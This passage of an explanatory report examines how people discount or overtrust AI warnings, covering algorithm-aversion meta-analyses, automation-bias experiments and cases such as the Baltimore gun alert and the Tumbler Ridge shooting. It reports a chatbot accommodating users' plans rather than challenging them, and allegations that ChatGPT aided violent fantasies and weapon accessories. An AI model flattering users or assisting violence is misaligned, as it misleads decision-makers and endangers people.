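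The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, whereas the director would be comparing the AI with a qualified engineer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) provides a closer comparison. In its forecasting task, people gave advice from a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and advice from a human expert a weight of 0.44. If the director gave those weights to the 10% estimate, the director's final estimate would be 5.3% when the advice came from the AI and 5.5% when it came from the expert, and the director would proceed in both cases.

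### What the meta-analyses found

By 2025 researchers had run enough experiments to combine the results in meta-analyses. These usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Here a negative value means people favoured the human. At −0.50, for instance, the average response to an AI would be at about the 31st percentile of responses to a human.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 such effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. People favoured the AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27), but favoured the human by a larger margin where either failed (d = −0.50). In an example about skin cancer from MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients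 may prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI because they feel that a medical decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 76,142 participants. The average effect was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. This aversion has shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of the AI's competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that some of the earlier aversion came from artificial experiments.

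An average like −0.21 depends heavily on which tasks researchers studied. If 38% of experiments met both of Qin and colleagues' conditions and the rest did not, their two figures would average to −0.21, and a different choice of tasks could move the average above zero without any change in people's attitudes. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, whereas *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to robots. Both meta-analyses compare studies that differ in many ways, so they provide better evidence that context matters than evidence of which feature of it matters.

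It is hard to tell how these results apply to a chemical plant, because consumers responded less negatively to AI in business and management than in public safety, and a warning about a runaway reaction belongs to both. Qin and colleagues also found that people showed more appreciation for AI in what they said than in what they did. The director's favourable opinion of the AI is therefore weak evidence that he or she would order a test on its advice.

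The person's role matters too. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only judge advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bystanders rated human and AI content about equally. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote from their own lives. A board member who reads the AI's report might therefore find it as convincing as an engineer's, while the director, who has to accept the four-month delay, might want to hear it from an engineer. A company that asks uninvolved staff whether they would trust its AI's warnings could also overestimate how much its decision-makers would trust them.

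### Warnings that name their source

Most of these experiments concern advice in general, but Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested warnings on social media posts. He analysed responses from 2,049 US adults who used Facebook or Twitter. Each saw eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The others saw a warning on every false post, attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it, and Horne converted these ratings to scales from −1 to 1.

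| Stated source of the warning | Fall in trust in false posts | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| The platform | 0.100 | 0.069 |

Warnings from every source reduced trust. Those from AI reduced it most, but the differences between AI and the other sources were small and no longer statistically significant once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. Earlier studies he cites had mixed results. In one, by Yaqub and colleagues, fact-checkers' warnings discouraged sharing the most and AI's the least. In Horne's study, the AI label probably did little to weaken the warnings and may have made them slightly more effective.

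The label made a clearer difference among people who distrusted news organisations. In this group, the AI warnings lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for warnings from fact-checkers. People who trusted the news media responded about equally to all four sources. Those who distrusted it may have seen AI as more neutral than journalists or fact-checkers. Similarly, a company director who believes that the safety department objects to every project might find a warning from an AI more credible. But a director who thinks the safety department configured the AI to raise objections would have no reason to prefer it.

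Horne's participants had little reason to resist a warning. The posts were not their own, they lost nothing by distrusting a post, and every warning they saw was correct. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a warning's source when all the other conditions favour accepting the warning.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested longer messages that gave reasons, which makes them more like the director's written finding. A language model wrote arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and each of 1,601 Americans read one. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one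 point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more).

The confidence interval is still consistent with a penalty of nearly a third of the message's effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed the label, the estimated penalty rose to 1.8 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Even so, messages labeled as AI-written kept most of their persuasive effect, perhaps because readers could judge the arguments for themselves. The researchers had deliberately chosen policies on which few people held firm views. A director who has already committed money and reputation to a project is likely to be harder to persuade, whoever wrote the message.

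### Advice about a person's own plan

Recent experiments with language models are closer to the director's situation, because people consult the AI about a decision of their own. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice. Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92) and its advice as far more convincing (d = 0.91).

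Their donations hardly reflected this preference. They averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Talking to the AI could still have lowered donations by as much as £10, but there is no sign that people followed the adviser they rated more highly. The ratings may partly reflect effort, since the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 65.

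The AI also gave people little to resist. It affirmed what they were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never openly challenged a plan. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named a figure, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the other person's view. A hazard warning could weaken in the same way, without the director discounting it. The AI's written report might describe the reaction as dangerous, but if the director then defends the project in a chat, the AI might settle on a milder assessment.

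Other studies of personal advice suggest that people are willing to act on what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. They may have been inclined to do what it suggested anyway. The paper also describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it was poorly justified. If the same is true of hazard warnings, improving the reasons in the AI's report could matter more than who is named as its author.

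Some researchers have built AI systems to disagree with people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) studies AI agents that argue with novice designers about their proposals. It also cites an experiment in which a language model challenged groups that were predicting risk. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under some conditions, made better decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI argued against the majority view in group discussions. Junior members described its effect on the outcome as subtle, but one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. In the director's team, a chemist with private doubts might find it easier to speak up after the AI has raised the same problem.

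*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested real warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, a browser extension used a second AI to check the answers that 45 people received from chatbots for problems such as invented facts or unjustified certainty. It recorded the problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged answers that they openly questioned, such as by asking for sources or disputing a claim, rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

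Challenges and corrections did rise, from 2.4% to 6.2% of flagged answers, while requests for sources fell. Participants could also have checked answers elsewhere without telling the chatbot, though they reported doing less checking of every kind while the warnings were visible. The extension flagged 44% of answers in the second week, mostly for minor problems, so ignoring many of the flags may have been sensible. No group in the study received the same flags from a person, so the weak response can't be attributed to algorithm aversion. The flags also concerned a chatbot's answers rather than the participants' own plans, which people may defend more strongly.

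### What this predicts for a hazard warning

Estimating the heat from a chemical reaction is a technical task that has little to do with anyone's personality. Qin and colleagues' framework therefore predicts that the director will welcome the AI's advice, provided the director also believes the AI is more capable than the plant's engineers. Researchers have tested this prediction many times with estimates and forecasts, though mostly ones with low stakes for the participant. The director may need a good deal of evidence to believe the AI is more capable. If the director doesn't believe it, the framework predicts aversion, even though the task is technical.

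A visible past error should instead make people more likely to discount a machine's warning. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this directly and repeatedly, but with numerical forecasts that were wrong by larger or smaller amounts. A false hazard warning is a more striking mistake, particularly if the director has just spent $50,000 on the test that disproved it. Experiments by Bliss and by Dixon show that people respond less to an alarm that has often been false, but they included no human adviser with the same record, so they can't show whether people responded less because the alarm came from a machine. An engineer who had raised fifty false alarms might have lost the director's confidence just as quickly.

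The director may also object that this project is a special case. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people expect humans to be better than algorithms at spotting exceptions to a rule, and Qin and colleagues found aversion where people want individual treatment. But the people who want such treatment are mostly patients and consumers who feel that they are unique, and none of the experiments described here tested whether managers give an AI less weight because they think their project is unique. The objection may also be less persuasive against a language model than against a statistical formula. A formula that uses nine facts about each plant could easily miss an unusual cooling system, whereas a language model can read the plant's design documents and explain why that system would still fail.

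Sometimes the objection will be correct. If the AI took its base rate from plants with an older type of reactor, the director should give its estimate less weight, as with an engineer who made the same mistake. Discounting the estimate is algorithm aversion only if the director would have accepted the same reasoning from an engineer.

An experiment could test these predictions with managers running real projects. An AI would write a report of a possible hazard in each project, and the researchers would vary whether they named the AI or an engineer as its author, and whether that author's previous warning had proved false. They would have to tell the managers the truth before anyone relied on the label. The main measure would be whether a manager paid for a test from the project's budget, because participants in Maier and colleagues' experiment trusted the AI more but gave its information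 no more weight when real money was at stake.

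## When people trust AI warnings, or AI silence, too much

The research director would also be wrong to order the four-month redesign in response to the AI's report without first paying for the $50,000 test. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides these errors into two types. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the director would by redesigning a safe reaction because of a false flag. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as the director would by overlooking a hazard in one of the eleven steps that the AI did not flag.

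Psychologists found both errors in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong directions even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Students without the aid monitored the instruments better. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed such errors to attention. People were most likely to skip their own checks when they had many other things to think about.

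### What an AI's silence is worth

When an AI gives no warning about a step, it may have analysed the step and found it safe, lacked the data to analyse it, or left out a doubt to keep the report short.

An AI's silence about hazards is even harder to interpret when the AI also designed the project. If it chose a solvent because it was wrong about the solvent's boiling point, it will probably repeat the error when it checks the design. Its silence is therefore poor evidence of safety at the steps where its design is worst.

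Suppose each of the eleven unflagged steps had a 0.2% chance of being hazardous before the AI checked it, so the chance of at least one hazard was about 2.2%. If the AI catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, its silence on all eleven lowers that chance to about 0.23%. If it catches only 30%, because it repeats the mistakes it made as the designer, the chance falls only to about 1.6%. With a possible loss of $100 million, the expected loss is about $230,000 in the first case and $1.6 million in the second. An independent review of the eleven steps could therefore be worth far more than the director would guess from the AI's general record. The one flag may even discourage such a review by suggesting that the AI checked the whole design and found only one problem.

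There is little evidence on how current AI systems cause omission errors. In the Houston emergency departments, 59% of patients with sepsis had no alert, but the researchers did not measure whether doctors looked less closely at those patients. In most of the recent experiments, the AI gives an explicit recommendation rather than staying silent.

The closest evidence comes from Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants sorted tissue images into "positive" and "negative" for an invented disease, with advice from a simulated AI whose errors were all false positives for some participants and all false negatives for others. In two of the three experiments, the type of error made no significant difference to how readily people followed the AI. So a false all-clear may mislead people about as easily as a false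 alarm. But the AI put a visible label on every image, even when it gave the all-clear, and silence might have a weaker or stronger effect.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Commission errors are much better documented. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

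| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the image in front of them, so they were neglecting visible evidence. Still, the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. A comparison with unaided work would separate these effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

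Errors in a language model's advice can also impair doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and critiquing AI, each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

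The doctors did not always copy the errors. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the planted errors did no harm in the three clean cases, and all the cases were about equally hard, the doctors were still right in about 62% of the flawed ones. The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but it can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI.

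Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what makes wrong advice convincing. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

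Doctors had good reason to give weight to citations, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where doctors mostly judged that a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% of the rest. Relying on citations caused problems in the minority of cases where a wrong answer looked well sourced. The counts are small, and the doctors judged the citations, so those already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. The result still matters for the director because a written hazard finding will usually cite sources too.

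Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had used a chatbot, and did barely better than chance. They took this as evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the trial did not deliberately include wrong advice to test whether doctors would reject it.

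### A robot's random advice

People may defer even more when they have little evidence of their own. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs, each shown for less than a second and marked as an ally or an enemy. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile.

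After participants made a first choice, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, but when it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final choices, no better than chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and follow-up interviews suggested that they took the task seriously.

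Some willingness to change their answers was sensible, because when two people who are each right 70% of the time and err independently disagree, each is equally likely to be right. But by switching more often than not, participants treated the robot as at least as accurate as themselves, although nobody had given them a reason to. The university's account mentions no human adviser who gave the same random advice, so the experiment doesn't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine. The robot also kept making comments such as "I hope you are right" while participants had two chances to reconsider, and a person who did that might have been just as persuasive.

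The director likewise cannot check the chemistry alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify. A director who defers to the AI because the chemistry is difficult will rely on the AI most where its mistakes are hardest to find.

### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN, came close to causing harm because the response had gone beyond planning. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air.

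An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

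The analyst seems to have shown automation bias. The officers who received the report may have made a different mistake. It looked like any other intelligence report, so they may not have known that a chatbot had produced its main claim, and they could have believed it even if they were sceptical of AI. The same could happen if an engineer rewrote a warning from the director's AI as an ordinary safety memo. The board would then be unable to tell how much of the memo anyone had checked.

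The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. In one source's view, the report "almost started a war". One near miss does not show how often such reports mislead the military, since nobody has counted the AI-assisted reports that were correct or were corrected sooner.

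### The Baltimore County gun alert

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system had flagged the boy, who had been eating crisps, as possibly carrying a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reported the findings and the school officials' timeline.

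The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from 9,500 school cameras. It had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them had required a call to the police. Trained safety staff therefore review each alert, and did so quickly in this case.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
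| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and zoomed in on the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

This case of automation bias is complicated because the principal did examine the evidence, though after an alert had suggested what to look for. Calling the police about a possible gun at a school could also be justified on a fairly small probability if nobody had yet checked the image. But the safety staff had checked it and corrected the alert 11 minutes before the principal raised the alarm, and their correction didn't stop either the principal or the police.

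Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Sending it so widely raised the chance that someone would respond, but also that they would do so without knowing the safety staff had dealt with it. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

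The student and three friends have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert, among others, in a complaint filed on 17 November 2026 (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*). The complaint, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, alleges that eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn, and that none of them had seen the cancellation. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the school officials' timeline and the complaint agree that staff had cancelled the alert well before the police arrived.

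### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

An obvious remedy is to remind people that AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in their tissue experiments, where participants had practised a simple rule for telling diseased samples from healthy ones. In the first experiment, 175 university students classified 60 samples with the AI's advice. The AI was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mixture of dark and light cells. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

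The researchers conclude that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy, but their detailed results support this only weakly. The group told the AI was "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. It did not differ significantly from the group told the AI was "80% correct".

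The group given no figure guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time. This was closer to the true rate of 16.7% than the other two groups' guesses, but the AI's errors had misled this group most. People can evidently know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still follow it when it is wrong.

The second experiment used a general message about errors and bias in AI, which also helped. The third added a group that worked without AI. Participants who had the biased AI and the message still made more errors than that group, so the warning reduced the damage from the AI but did not eliminate it.

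Telling people to distrust AI advice seems to help less. In two experiments by Peters and Scharlau (2025), participants classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, while the AI's advice got worse. TRR 318, their research centre at Paderborn University, reports that telling participants to question every piece of advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Peters adds that the instruction had hardly any effect on how people used the advice, so any harm was probably small. Participants noticed the AI's errors unprompted and trusted it less. Their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved again.

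General distrust is a poor remedy because it applies equally to good and bad advice. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's answers corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Refusing to change any answer would have avoided the 23 errors but lost the 110 corrections, so the doctors needed some way to tell good advice from bad.

Explanations do not reliably keep people from trusting AI too much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

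A disclaimer on the director's report, such as "This system makes mistakes", could even do harm. It gives a director who dislikes the flag a reason to skip the test, and does little to make anyone examine the other eleven steps. If the AI has not checked those steps, saying so in the report would be more useful.

### How people can both discount and overtrust AI

This evidence is consistent with the finding that people dismiss alerts and give advice too little weight, because the same people can make both errors. Anyone who moves partway towards every piece of advice, for example, will give too little weight to good advice and too much to bad advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 36% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up their own correct answer in 35% of the cases where the model was wrong.

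People's earlier experience with a system explains part of the difference between studies. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that participants would not form a bad first impression. People in the experiments on algorithm aversion had often seen the algorithm err before they chose whether to use it, and doctors who override prescribing alerts have seen thousands of bad ones. People are therefore likely to trust an AI too much after a short, clean record and too little after a long record of false alarms.

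Convenience may matter as much. In most of the experiments on automation bias, agreeing with the AI saves people the effort of working out an answer. A prescribing alert, by contrast, interrupts a doctor who has already decided and creates more work. If people tend to do whatever is easiest, they will accept a suggested rating and click past an alert.

Dismissing the flag and trusting the AI's silence both let the pilot run go ahead on time, so both are convenient for the director. A director could dismiss the AI's warning about one step and still take its silence about the other eleven as evidence that they are safe. No experiment described here tests this combination, but discounting warnings would not protect a director from trusting silence too much.

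### Advice that fits what people already believe

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what a person already believes. The term comes from *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. None of the three found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third repeated the design with civil servants and found no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants more careful. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

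The direct evidence is mixed and does not suggest that people are especially selective in using AI advice. It concerns stereotypes in public administration, although *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* cites it when discussing doctors.

The Baltimore County case raises the same issue. The student, who is Black, was sitting with teammates, and his grandfather has asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white. The inspector general found that the software showed no bias, but that does not answer his question about how the principal responded to it.

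Selective adherence is hard to prove, because people often have good reason to favour advice they agree with. In the drone experiments, participants almost always kept their choice when the robot agreed, and felt more confident in it. If both had been right 70% of the time and had erred independently, agreement would have raised the chance that the choice was correct to about 84%, and disagreement would have lowered it to 50%, so participants would have been right to treat the two differently. Their mistake was to treat the robot's advice as informative when it was not.

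The same applies to hazard warnings. By the earlier figures, the AI's flags are right 1.8% of the time, while its decisions not to flag a project are right about 99.99% of the time. A director who doubts a flag but trusts the AI when it flags nothing may just be accounting for how rare hazards are.

A director would show bias by demanding more evidence before accepting an unwelcome result than before accepting an equally reliable welcome one. Suppose the reaction is hazardous, and the heat-release test catches such hazards 90% of the time. Each request for another test would look diligent, but a director who retested after every bad result and stopped at the first good one would wrongly clear the reaction 27% of the time within three tests, compared with 10% for a single test, if the tests err independently.

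This is even easier with a chatbot, because asking again takes almost no effort. The director could rephrase the question or add reassuring details until the AI gave a milder answer, then show the board only that answer. One protection is to decide before seeing the first result how many tests to run and how to combine them, so that good and bad results get the same scrutiny.

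## Why organisations may not act on a warning they have received

An organisation may also fail to act on a warning after people have read it, checked it and found it alarming. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025, when some employees wanted to call the police about a ChatGPT user but the company did not call them.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

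An automated system that looks for abuse flagged the account in June 2025. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

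O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack, when her name became public. After an investigation, the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and taken part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (summarised in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

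The detector therefore worked, the message reached people who read it, and some of them believed it. The failure came at the last step, acting on the warning, and the parties disagree about who was responsible. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September, after seven families had sued in April. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat and recommended telling the police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision.

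OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision. One complaint makes its claim about the head of global affairs "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand.

The dispute affects the remedy as well as the blame. If the investigators applied a bad rule, OpenAI can fix the problem by changing it. But if executives worried about publicity overruled the investigators, a better rule would help little, because the same executives could overrule the next recommendation. On either account, the employees who wanted to call the police apparently could not make that decision themselves.

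OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the words "imminent and credible" but describes the same flexibility about how a user might reveal such a risk.

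Some of these changes may have come before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. An organisation that lowers its threshold has good reason to review cases that fell just short of the old one. O'Leary does not mention such a review, which might have brought this account back to someone's attention.

### A threshold that the case could not meet

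The attack came eight months after the flag. According to a US criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, he and the attacker discussed their preparations in messages that began in November 2025. The reviewers may therefore have been right that nothing was imminent in June, in which case they applied the rule correctly but it led to the wrong decision.

Requiring a danger to be imminent makes sense for someone who will keep watching. A doctor who is unsure about a patient can look again in an hour, and waiting often brings better evidence with little added risk. OpenAI banned the account just as it decided that the evidence was not yet strong enough, so it could no longer observe the user. The research director would make a similar mistake by ruling that the AI's flag was inconclusive and then telling the AI to stop analysing the reaction.

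The two responses OpenAI considered also did very different things. A ban needs little evidence, loses the company one customer and stops that account from being misused, but it does almost nothing to reduce the danger that the user will shoot someone. Banning the user can make an organisation feel that it has dealt with the warning, even though it has only addressed its own part in the problem.

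Even if a referral doesn't lead to an immediate arrest, it can add to what police already know about a person. Police already knew this user. The Wall Street Journal reports that they had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Nobody had both this history and the chats, which OpenAI held.

Suppose the chats alone implied a 0.1% chance of a serious attack, and a history like hers was twenty times as common among future attackers as among other people who write such chats. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the chance at about 2%. That might justify a visit and a check on whether the guns were back in the house. Like the director's $50,000 test, a referral is fairly inexpensive, so under the cost-loss rule it needs much less evidence than an arrest does.

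*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, asserting that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police had already judged her dangerous enough to take the guns away, and later returned them to their lawful owner, so they might also have filed OpenAI's report and done nothing.

### Hindsight and the cost of reporting more

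Anyone who reads about the June flag now knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The reviewers saw one alarming account among many. Anyone judging their decision fairly has to consider all the accounts that looked equally alarming but led to no harm.

OpenAI employees urged a referral in June 2025, without hindsight, which is strong evidence against the company. But their advice is hard to evaluate without knowing how often they gave it. Leaders had little excuse for refusing this referral if it was one of three recommended that year, but the employees being right once is much weaker evidence if they recommended three thousand. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April statement gives the number of similar flags or referrals.

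An example with invented numbers shows what we could learn from the real ones, which are missing. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year look alarming to a first reviewer, and ten of their users go on to attack someone. A closer review picks out 500 of the accounts, including those of five of the ten attackers. Police spend ten hours on each report and prevent one in five of the attacks they are warned about.

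| | Report the 500 | Report all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that concern a future attacker | 1% | 0.1% |
| Police hours | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks prevented | 1 | 2 |
| People reported who would not have attacked anyone | 495 | 9,990 |

If police time costs $100 an hour, preventing the first attack costs $500,000. Reporting everyone else costs another $9.5 million and prevents one more attack. Most people would probably accept the first cost, even though 99% of those reports would be false. Spending the additional $9.5 million is debatable even without counting the loss of privacy.

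OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes people and their families. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports the company's view that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, and people who fear being reported may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

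These are good arguments against reporting all 10,000 but weaker ones against reporting the 500. A threshold of "credible and imminent" could exclude most of the 500 as well. Outsiders can't tell which situation OpenAI was in, partly because they haven't seen the chats. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company would not give the chats to the province.

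### Why a believed warning stalls

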